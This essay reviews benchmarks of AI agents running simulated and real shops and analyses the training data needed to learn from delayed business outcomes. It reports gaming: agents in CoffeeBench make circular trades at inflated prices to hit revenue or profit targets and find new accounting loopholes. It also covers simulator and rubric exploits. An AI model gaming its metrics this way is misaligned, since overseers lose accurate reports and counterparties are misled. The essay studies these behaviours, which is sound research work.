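*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people by having each run an online shop for a simulated year, with products and demand taken from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. Each shop started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000 yuan deposit, and bought items from suppliers only after customers had ordered them. Sales were visible quickly, but refunds, bad reviews and fines came later.

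Three people with no e-commerce experience ended with an average of about 218,000 yuan. The best of 16 combinations of model and agent software averaged about 59,000 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average. Three people are a small sample, but the gap is large. Experienced sellers might have done better.

Other simulations compare agents against fixed rules or human-designed strategies. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a cross-border shop ten times, starting with $80,000, and 51% of the runs lost money. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market for 500 days and replaced the agents one at a time with a rule-based chief executive. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated six companies that grow, roast and sell coffee, and scored the model that ran one of the two roasters.

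| Study | Simulated business | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Software startup, 500 days | Claude Fable 5: $12.6 million (best of 3 runs) | Fixed rules: $15.8 million |
| Shi and colleagues | Online shop, 365 days | Qwen3.7-Max: 59,000 yuan (average of 3) | Three novices: 218,000 yuan; fixed rules: 24,000 yuan |
| Pan and colleagues | Cross-border shop | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $188,000 (average of 10) | Best strategy designed by experts: $436,000 |
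| Yan and colleagues | Eight rival companies, 500 days | GPT-6 Astra: gain of $117,000 (average of 24) | Fixed rules: loss of $47,000 |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Coffee roaster, 90 days | Claude Sonnet 5.5: profit of $15,900 (average of 3) | Fixed rules: profit of $3,200 |

The best models now beat simple rules in three of these five simulations. Yan and colleagues' comparison is fairer to the models than Chen and colleagues' in one respect, because they chose their rules using separate simulated markets. But those rules lost money, so they are a weak benchmark, and only three of the eight models beat them. The third, Qwen 3.8 Max, made so little that its average switched between profit and loss when Yan and colleagues repeated some of the runs. Chen and colleagues' 16 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, so a newer model may already have passed their $15.8 million.

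No model in the table beat people or an expert-designed strategy. Pan and colleagues' strategy used only information that the agents could also see. It updated its estimates of demand from sales and used them to set prices, advertising and orders. But its designers had also built the market, so they knew which things mattered.

### Common failures

Some agents gradually stop acting. Shi and colleagues compared each player's least active 30 days in MerchantBench, where an agent can act twice a day. The three people acted at every opportunity, while Qwen3.7-Max, in the setup that earned the most, acted at 22% of them. Over the year, the people used their tools about six times as often as Qwen3.7-Max and handled almost five times as many orders.

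Acting often was not enough to do well, however. Even in its quietest month, GPT-5.6 Sol with simpler agent software acted at 99% of its opportunities, yet it ended with only 41,000 yuan. It kept 51% of its sales revenue as profit, compared with 35% for the people, but the people sold about eight times as much.

Agents also often seem to become cautious after early success. In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 tried many strategies at first but became more passive once it had built up some cash, while Fable kept changing its plans until late in the run. In Business Arena, Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its starting money.

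A summary of *MerchantBench* on the AI website Hugging Face says that agents also failed to respond to late feedback and used their notes to reinforce wrong assumptions. For example, an agent that checks only sales will keep selling a product even if buyers ask for refunds weeks later.

Agents rely on notes because the record of a year of business is too long for a model to process at once. In CEO-Bench, the agent software clears the record of past actions each simulated week and keeps only a file that the agent has written. In YC-Bench, an agent sees its last 20 turns and its own notes. In two thirds of the YC-Bench runs, the agent never listed any clients to avoid in its notes, so it could accept another contract from a client that had already cost it money.

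A wrong note can be worse than a missing one. Suppose sales fall in the week after a price rise because a rival has launched a better product, and the agent writes down that customers will not pay more than $20. A month later, the agent no longer has the reasoning behind the note and treats the note as a fact. If it never charges more than $20 again, it won't get the sales data that could correct the mistake. Blaming the price is superstitious learning, and avoiding higher prices afterward is the hot stove effect.

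AI agents do not always act on the information they have. In one Business Arena run, MiniMax M2.5 recognised that shipping costs varied by country, but its pricing program charged the same price everywhere. As a result, 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than they cost to deliver. Other agents recovered from their mistakes. On day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, so it stopped its old program, sold off the slow products and raised prices that had been too low.

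Whether agents improve with practice during a run is the closest question to the one researchers have asked about executives. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models that ran online stores for a simulated year and bargained with suppliers. Across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most, but Alibaba's researchers also built the test, so this result needs an independent check.

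High profit can also hide a weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in E-Commerce Bench, turning 100,000 yuan into an average of 1.43 million, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. It might not have come first in a market with more fraud.

### Inflated sales

Goodhart's law may also apply to an agent that a board judges by one number. Sugiura and colleagues tested this by telling the agents that ran both coffee roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. They also told the agents that profit was irrelevant and that the agents could decide how to reach the target. No model had reached that revenue in 30 days without a target.

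GPT-6 Astra ran one of the two roasters in every run. It proposed that they sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price. Each would report $30,000 of revenue, but neither would be richer because they would owe each other the same amount. When another copy of Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro ran the other roaster, the two companies made a trade like this in all three runs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, they did so in two of three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, replying that the trade would have "no real economic substance".

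When their target was $8,000 in profit instead of revenue, two Astra agents each sold the other 1 kg of unroasted coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each reported a profit of almost $12,000 because its accounts valued the unsold kilogram it had bought at $12,000. Inflated trades took place in six of the 12 runs with a profit target, and in one of 12 when the simulator revalued leftover stock at market prices. The two Astra agents then found another way to inflate profits. Towards the end of the run, they stopped selling their best coffee to shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept.

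These trades need a willing partner, and real companies also face auditors and the law. In the main 90-day runs, where agents had no target, none of the tested agents traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, ended the trades at inflated prices. The experiment shows what some agents do under heavy pressure with no stated limits, but not how often they would do it in a company with ordinary rules. However, the agents' response to revaluation suggests that fixing one accounting loophole may lead a capable agent to look for another.

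### A real shop

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers through chat messages, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

Anthropic reported that the shop lost money, with its net worth falling from about $1,000 to under $800. The agent did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees talked it into giving discounts. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but began offering them again within days.

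Late feedback cannot explain these errors. The agent could have seen the loss on each metal cube at the time of the sale.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a second version of the agent had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks and had opened shops in New York and London. It used newer models and had better tools for tracking costs. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, a routine much like those in the World Management Survey. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less.

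People still had to step in. In one case, the agents were ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, until an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts.

Both accounts come from the company that makes the model, and the shops were tiny. Most customers were employees of that company, and some enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Ordinary customers would probably try to trick it less, but some would have more to gain from it.

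### What a simulated score predicts

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. In the paper that introduced it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the simulation. A few months later, the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money running Project Vend's real shop. This is a single comparison between two different models, but it is a reason not to treat a good score in a simulation as evidence that an agent can run a real business.

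Scores seem to measure some general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol came first or second in CEO-Bench, E-Commerce Bench and CEO Arena, and had the highest average in MerchantBench across the two kinds of agent software. But other models' rankings vary between simulations. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most in YC-Bench and Gemini 3.1 Pro was not among the top three, but in Business Arena Gemini came first and Opus 4.6 was well behind.

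A score also depends on the software around the model. In CEO-Bench, Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with their makers' own coding tools than with Chen and colleagues' simple setup. In MerchantBench, the more elaborate of the two kinds of agent software raised final assets by 53% on average.

A company can also earn a high score at other companies' expense. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from the rule-based chief executive in CEO Arena, its company gained about $132,000, but the eight companies together ended up about $90,000 worse off. Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead in CoffeeBench came largely from paying farmers less. An owner might be happy with either result, but in a real market suppliers could find other buyers and rivals could respond in ways the designers did not include.

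The simulations also leave out much of what makes strategy difficult. Chen and colleagues reduced the product to a single quality number because they could not reliably judge an agent's ideas for changing it, and they omitted fundraising, security and legal compliance. Any simulated market also has fixed rules that an agent can discover, such as how much quality a customer expects at a given price, whereas nobody could have written down the equivalent rules for Canadian shoppers in 2011. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because an agent that goes bankrupt in a simplified market is unlikely to do better in a real one.

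Unlike real companies, simulations are easy for researchers to repeat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra in CoffeeBench by about $1,600, but its profit varied by about $3,500 from run to run. By the formula used earlier for the Indian factory owners, it would take about 34 runs of each model to tell them apart reliably, which would cost about $8,400 at an average of $124 a run. The same comparison with real companies would take 68 similar coffee roasters, each run by an agent for three months.

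## How much data would it take to train AI on real business outcomes?

Training an AI agent on the results of real companies would take far more companies than the 68 coffee roasters needed to compare two agents. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate how much more computation training takes when feedback is slow. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Cotra used the human brain, the genome and evolution as guides to how much computation such a system would need.

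### The formula

For systems about the size of the brain, Cotra estimates

training computation = F × H × K × P^α.

- F is the number of calculations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person gets in a second (about four words of reading). Her central guess is 10¹⁶.
- P is the number of parameters, for which she guesses about 3 × 10¹⁴.
- K and α turn the number of parameters into the number of training examples the model needs. Her worked example uses 1,700 and 0.8.
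- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each example.

Her example is a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes 10¹¹ calculations per subjective second, 3 billion parameters, and an hour of play per training example. Training would then take about 65 billion examples and 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. If each example lasted a year instead of an hour, the same formula would give a cost 8,760 times as high, or almost $2 trillion.

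AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of effective horizon length as how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The effective horizon is longer when results are late, noisy or rare, or when early measures are poor guides to the final result, and business strategy has all of these problems.

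Cotra called effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she made three estimates.

| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

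She based her argument for the long horizon on evolution rather than business. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution had selected for this ability over generations lasting months or years.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, from the AI trends research organisation Epoch, applies the idea to companies by comparing running one with balancing a pole on one's hand. Someone balancing a pole sees the effect of a movement in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years, so the horizon could be up to 100 million times longer. If the formula held, training a model to run a company would take up to 100 million times as much computation as training a model of the same size to balance a pole.

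### Shorter lessons within long ones

Epoch's review questions whether the multiplier is so large, because people who learn to run a company probably learn much of it from feedback that arrives far sooner than annual results. The Indian weaving companies, for example, cut their defects by looking at them every day. But the review points out that nobody knows how to divide a long task into shorter ones, or how much each shorter task matters.

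Cotra had anticipated some of this, noting that a model may need only a few long examples if what it has to learn from them is simple. Suppose training takes a million examples of one second and 100 examples of 10,000 seconds. The average example lasts about two seconds. The real mixture is unknown, and small differences in it can change the average a lot. In one of her models, a fraction q of the examples last one second, a fraction q of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2.

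Models can also transfer skills to longer tasks. A language model learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which gives it feedback at every step. Epoch concludes that applying the formula directly to a long task will overestimate the computation needed, and that the horizon length is too hard to measure for useful forecasts. It describes this conclusion as weak, and still thinks the formula might hold for training without such shortcuts.

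Cotra's most important point for business is that a model may have to act only at the start of an example, after which the consequences play out without it. An agent that spent a week analysing Canada before signing leases would use a week's computation, even if the result took four years. For decisions like this, the formula greatly overstates the computation needed. It also leaves out the money the company risks and the years it waits, which matter more than the computation.

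### Games and handwritten digits

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) at OpenAI tested parts of the formula by training models of many sizes on three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task. Across these, the best model size for a given amount of computation followed a similar mathematical pattern to that of language models, but the multiplier varied far more. To use computation efficiently, a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the toy task. In earlier work on models that generate text or images, the corresponding gap between images and text was about 20-fold.

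In the toy task, a model labels pictures of handwritten digits and immediately learns whether each label was right. No label affects the next picture. Hilton and colleagues made learning harder by also crediting each reward to earlier labels, over horizons of up to 256 steps. This adds noise, because the earlier labels did not affect the reward. The researchers then counted how many pictures a model needed to reach 99% accuracy.

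The number of examples needed was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If a task needs a million examples when credit is immediate, and 10,000 more for each step of horizon, going from one step to 100 only doubles the total, to 2 million. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 raises it about fiftyfold, to 101 million. Cotra's assumption that the amount of training needed rises in proportion to the horizon is therefore about right for long horizons and too pessimistic for short ones. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether any realistic task has a fixed part small enough to ignore.

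The experiment supports the claim that harder credit assignment increases the data needed for training, but the toy task was very different from business. Its rewards were not late, rare or noisy, and the model did not have to discover new strategies. Hilton and colleagues also trained their models from scratch. They estimate that their model would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 play to learn what a person learns in 50 to 500 hours, and they expect the gap to be smaller for models that already have useful knowledge.

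Later researchers have continued this work in games and with language models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used small training runs in two games to predict the results of runs up to about 100 times larger. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), citing Hilton and colleagues, argues that the length of a language-model agent's practice tasks should depend on its current competence. Neither paper studies results that take months to arrive.

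### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's main forecast put transformative AI around the 2050s, which now looks late to many people in the field. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more out of the same computation. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, and Epoch later estimated about 200%. Alexander reports that horizon length made little difference, since using only the middle estimate, with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed the date. The error is therefore poor evidence about whether long feedback multiplies the computation needed for training.

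Alexander also argues that the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours. Here Alexander is treating Cotra's effective horizon length as the same as the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that a task's length is how long successful attempts take people with suitable expertise. Examples range from picking the file likely to contain a password, which takes seconds, to repairing a scrambled neural network, which takes about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, and METR has measured longer ones since.

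Feedback delay is different from both. A programmer may need a month to rewrite a piece of software, but a computer can test it within minutes, so the task is long and the delay is short. A manager can approve a lease in an afternoon but may have to wait four years to learn whether it was a good idea.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, partly because computers can check them easily, as Rein says on AXRP. Rising time horizons are good evidence that skills learned on short tasks transfer to longer ones, but they do not show that a model can learn from results that arrive late. An agent with a time horizon of a month could still do no better than chance at choosing which country a company should enter.

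### One bit per attempt

Recent arguments about the limits of reinforcement learning concern how few bits of information a model can learn from each attempt. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known version of the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

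When a model learns by predicting text, it gets about 3 bits of information from each token for most of training. When it learns from success or failure, it gets at most one bit at the end of each attempt. Ord estimates that reasoning models trained on attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. A task that takes a person an hour and a half might take a model a million tokens, which would give less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord also quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who says that learning one bit per month from month-long projects would be slow.

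One bit is also the maximum. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, each result gives on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

as Dwarkesh Patel explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. This is 1 bit when half succeed, 0.47 when a tenth do and 0.08 when a hundredth do. Most new ventures fail, so their results would give less than a bit each.

Ord lists several reasons not to take the comparison too literally. A reward that gives partial credit, such as an amount of profit, can carry more than one bit. Much of the text on the internet is of little use, while the result of a task is always relevant to that task. Reinforcement learning had also clearly worked, since it had produced models that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems. He guesses that it teaches narrow skills well and general ones poorly. If so, an agent rewarded for running coffee roasters might learn little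 that helps it run a bank.

Computation is another problem. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since the models Ord studied.

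Patel argues that a repeat entrepreneur learns very little from the one bit of information about whether her last company succeeded, and that most of what she knows comes from everything she saw along the way. This fits evidence that founders improve little after a failure but do better with experience in the same industry. It also suggests that the final result is a small part of what an AI system could learn from a real company. But the final result matters most for judging whether the overall strategy was good, which observations along the way seldom settle.

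### Ten thousand companies at once

AI Futures Project points out that an AI in a data centre cannot practise founding a company a billion times a day. A developer could instead run many real ventures at once. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 copies of the same agent each run a small venture for a year with $200,000. This costs $2 billion, about what Target's Canadian operations lost before tax, and produces 10,000 results after one year. A single venture would also have taken a year, so running them in parallel solves the scarcity of results without shortening the delay.

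If a tenth of the ventures succeed, the 10,000 yes-or-no results contain about 4,700 bits. At 3 bits per token, a model gets that much information from about 1,600 tokens of ordinary text, or a few pages, though the bits from the ventures are far more valuable.

If half the ventures use one version of the agent and half use another, the developer could reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to about 11.5%, according to the formula used earlier for the Indian factory owners. Most training steps produce smaller improvements, which would be too hard to distinguish from chance.

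The developer would probably want to compare more than two strategies. Suppose differences between strategies cause one hundredth as much variance in results as luck does. We can apply the reliability formula by grouping ventures by strategy instead of by manager. With 100 ventures per strategy, half the variance in the average results used to rank the strategies would come from real differences between them and half from luck.

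That calculation assumes that each venture's luck is independent, but the ventures share one economy. A boom that lifts every venture equally does no harm, because it cancels out when the developer compares them. A boom that helps some strategies more than others does not cancel out. If interest rates fall, ventures that borrow heavily will look well run. Suppose that 2% of the variance due to luck comes from events that affect every venture with the same strategy in the same year. With n ventures per strategy spread evenly over Y years,

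reliability = 1 / (1 + 2/Y + 98/n).

| Strategies tried | Ventures per strategy | Reliability if all luck is independent | Reliability with shared luck, one year | Reliability with shared luck, spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With shared luck, one year of results can never give a reliability above a third, however many ventures the developer pays for. Spreading the same ventures over ten years helps a great deal when comparing few strategies, because each year brings different conditions. With 1,000 strategies, the developer has too few ventures for each, and more years barely help. The true share of shared luck is unknown and could be larger than 2%, especially if the ventures sell similar things and compete for the same customers.

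Reinforcement learning also proceeds in rounds, because the improved agent has to try again before the developer can improve it further. If results take a year to arrive, ten rounds take ten years, whether each round has 100 ventures or 100,000. One year's profit is only an early measure of whether a company will last. A startup's eventual success typically takes 8 to 12 years to show, so a developer that started today and rewarded agents for that success could not begin its second round until the mid-2030s.

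## What could replace real business outcomes in training?

Developers who don't want to wait a decade for a startup's result can get an earlier reward by building simulated companies, grading decisions instead of results, asking questions whose answers are already known, or training on the short tasks that make up a manager's job.

### Simulated companies

A simulator can run several attempts from the same day with the same customers and suppliers, so any difference in profit between attempts comes from the agent's decisions. This removes most of the noise and shows what would have happened if the agent had decided differently.

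Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, used this feature in a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. An agent orders stock every morning for 90 days, and a restaurant that receives too little orders less in later weeks. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on four simulated businesses. Each exercise began on a morning late in an old run by a stronger model. The agent played out the rest of the quarter four times from that morning, and an attempt earned a reward only if it made more money than the old run had.

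The trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter on a business not used in training, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model. The standard error of that $1,489 improvement was $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The trained model was steadier, losing more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, compared with three for the untrained model. But a fixed buying rule made an average profit of $6,412 across the six businesses in the benchmark. The training run was also very small, at 64 attempts.

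All six businesses follow the same simulated rules, so this experiment does not test transfer to a different simulator. Jeong and Yoon (2026) come closer to testing this in *AgentMercury*. They generated 4,783 simulated business software systems, in which a program checks whether the agent has left the company's records in the right state. After training there, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 12.3 to 15.7 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office work that they had not designed the systems for. Its mathematics competition score also rose, from 45.9 to 56.0, so much of what it learned was probably general reasoning. The rewards were for correct records, and no simulated company made or lost money.

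Training strengthens whatever scores highest in the simulator, including tricks that would fail outside it. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) found loopholes in *StoreBench*, their simulated online clothes shop. Simulated customers judged a product's price by the median across all its sizes, even those out of stock, so an agent could list a cheap size that it did not have and charge more for the others. An agent could also get full credit for handling a return while refunding only 80% of the money. The researchers closed these loopholes, and a program that tries every known trick now scores 0.04, against 0.46 to 0.76 for simple, honest strategies. They can't test for tricks that nobody has found. In CoffeeBench, agents that inflated their profits found a new way to do so when the accounting rules changed.

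A simulator can also be wrong about situations missing from its data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained control programs in simulators built from 10,000 recorded moments of a robot walking, none of which was a fall. At most 0.2% of episodes in these simulators ended in a fall, but the same programs fell in all 80 episodes outside the simulators. Similarly, an agent trained in a business simulator built from the records of surviving companies might learn that heavy borrowing is safe, because no company in the data went bankrupt.

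Simulated customers are often too easy to deal with. Agents in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people and up to 77.8% when language models played the customers. The simulated customers volunteered the relevant information at the start and never became really frustrated.

Varying the simulator makes tricks less useful, because a trick has to work in every version. The seller agent in *Learning to Sell* (2026) kept its lead over untrained models when researchers changed the buyers, the market's size and the type of product. But a simulator cannot teach an agent about rival responses that its designers did not expect. *RehearsalBench* (2026) comes closer to strategy than the simulated shops. Its agents plan a change to a simulated bank and can pay for evidence or a short pilot first, but its designers leave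 training on it to future work.

### Grading the decision

Graders can judge a decision before anyone knows the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual method for language models. For each question, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria based on an expert's reference answer and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

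A memo recommending that Target enter Canada could earn points for comparing its sales forecast with other retailers' foreign entries, requiring a working supply chain before the first store opened, and stating the loss at which Target would stop. It would earn the same points whether or not hackers later stole customers' data in the United States. Market luck therefore doesn't affect the reward, as long as the graders don't know the result. If they do, luck affects the reward through outcome bias.

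A model trained on graders' judgements can only learn what they recognise as good. It may still do better than individual graders, because it can apply their criteria more consistently and find answers they would not have thought of. But if graders don't recognise a better idea, the model gets no reward for it and learns to avoid it. Venture investors seem to give too much weight to founders' backgrounds, and a model trained on their grades would learn to do the same. Grading is safer for factory routines, because the trial in India showed that the recommended routines worked.

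A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without improving its answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models on rubrics that add up points, a separate measure of how appropriate the answers were fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Adding material was the easiest way to gain points. In medicine, naming a criterion without analysing it gained 32% as much as adding real but unrequested content. A different scoring method cut that to 6%. A model writing a business memo could similarly gain points by mentioning "competitor response" without analysing it.

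Developers can check a rubric before training on it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trains on a rubric only if its scores agree with a label based on how well a search query worked. People can judge a search query straight away, but the equivalent label for a market entry is the late, noisy result that the rubric was supposed to replace.

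### Questions with known answers

A language model's training data contains little about events after its cutoff date, so developers can ask the model to predict later events that have already happened and score its answers immediately. Vela Research used a similar method when it trained a model on founders' known outcomes.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles. The paper illustrates the format with a question from after the training period, which asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average score is

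p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²,

which is highest when q equals p. The model therefore earns the most by stating its real confidence.

This score gave the model little reason to guess at hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, even with the best choice of q, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added a point for each right answer, which raises that average to 0.11 without changing the best q. The model then answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time.

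The trained model scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, on a combined measure of accuracy and calibration across 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points. Calibration also improved on tests of science and general knowledge.

The more recent *Do Your Own Research* (2026) found similar gains in calibration with less data. Training a model on about 2,100 questions reduced its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.185 to 0.128. Its forecasts scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better, but that difference is too small to matter. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25 on the ordinary version of this scale, so the forecasts may have been of little use on these questions.

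Chandak and colleagues took several steps to prevent leakage. More than 40% of their selected questions contained the answer, so they had a model rewrite those questions and deleted any that still revealed it. Training without this step made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. They trained only on events up to April 2025, when the developer released the original model. The forecaster could read only news articles from a fixed archive that were published at least a month before the answer was known, because websites update old pages and search engines rank them using later information. Small leaks are hard to avoid. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), where models predicted market prices, an audit found that eight of 1,024 news summaries contained the price or a figure close to it.

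Most business forecasts are numbers, but Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numeric answers. Their questions also came from the news, which rarely covers ordinary companies' decisions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that researchers have not tested this kind of training with real money or in tournaments against experts.

Practising on forecasts also brings back the feedback delay. Suppose a model's data end in early 2025 and a company that entered Canada in 2022 leaves in 2026. The data already cover the first three years, so the model practises forecasting only one year ahead. To practise forecasting four years ahead, a developer needs a model whose data end four years ago, or has to wait. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that one result can score forecasts made on several dates, which gives more practice per result. But 16 quarterly forecasts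 of whether one company will leave Canada still depend on the same chance events.

Forecasting questions also cannot teach a model which decision is better. A model can learn to predict that a company will leave Canada without learning whether the company should have entered, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had stayed out.

### Short tasks

Some parts of a manager's job give quick results. A company can test a price on its website within weeks, and a program can check whether a financial model's figures add up. An employer can compare a hiring screen's scores with how recruits perform months later, though only for the people it hired. Developers who train AI models on such tasks are betting that a model that does each part well will also do the whole job well.

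StoreBench provides some support. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on five tasks lasting 7 to 15 days, then tested it on 11 other tasks lasting 30 to 45 days in the same shop. Its average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of profitable attempts rose from 3% to 72%. The model learned to send orders on time and handle returns, but it still did little restocking or repricing. It passed only three of 99 attempts and did worse than a simple checklist on all 11 tasks.

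Bansal and colleagues first tried to train their wholesale agent only to reorder onions. Its score on that task improved, but the business's profit over 90 days fell. The reward for onions didn't account for effects on the rest of the business. Suppliers charge extra for small orders, so the best onion order depends on what else is on the truck, and cash spent on onions can't be spent on tomatoes.

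More capable models also fail to connect their forecasts to their stocking decisions. In 107 of 136 cases where leading models wrote down a demand forecast for a product, they stocked less than 60% of that forecast. When Bansal and colleagues replayed some of the shortages with the extra orders indicated in the models' notes, profit rose.

Longer tasks can also require skills that short ones don't. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model completed every short workflow, but only five of 20 that were twice as long and none of 20 that were four times as long. If small, independent errors at each step had caused these failures, a model that finished a quarter of the double-length workflows would have finished only half of the short ones. Models trained on the longer workflows completed them, so the length itself was not the obstacle. But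 developers can't train on a full-length market entry without waiting years.

### Should a company close its toaster line?

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances would save $1 million a year by closing its toaster line. Toaster buyers also buy other products that earn the company $5 million a year. Closing the line is a good decision if the company would lose less than 20% of those earnings as a result. A 5% loss would be $250,000 a year, well below the savings, while a 30% loss would be $1.5 million.

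| Substitute | Signal for the decision | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company | Profit over five simulated years with and without toasters | The designers chose the share of business that leaves |
| Expert grading | Points for asking how much other business would leave | The graders don't know the answer either |
| Known answers | Score for predicting sales at companies that closed a product line | What those companies would have sold if they had kept it |
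| Short tasks | Accuracy of the cost calculation, and profit from toaster price tests | Lost sales of other products after the closure |

A developer could add the four signals together, but they may share the same mistake. If the simulator's designers and the graders both believe that about 5% of the business would leave if the line closed, the simulator will show a gain and the graders will approve the closure. The past cases may also make closing look harmless, because companies usually close lines that are already failing. An agent would then earn high rewards for closing the line even if 30% of the business would actually leave.

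Averaging several signals reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. If the errors of four equally noisy signals have a correlation of 0.6, averaging them removes 30% of the error variance, compared with 75% if the errors are independent. Training an agent on the signals' total also pushes it towards whichever signal is easiest to game.

The signals will sometimes disagree. To decide which to trust, the developer needs to know how often each has been right about real closures. By the calculation used earlier for managers, distinguishing a signal that is right 60% of the time from random guessing would take about 150 closures with known results. Even then, the developer would have to estimate what each company would have earned by keeping the line.
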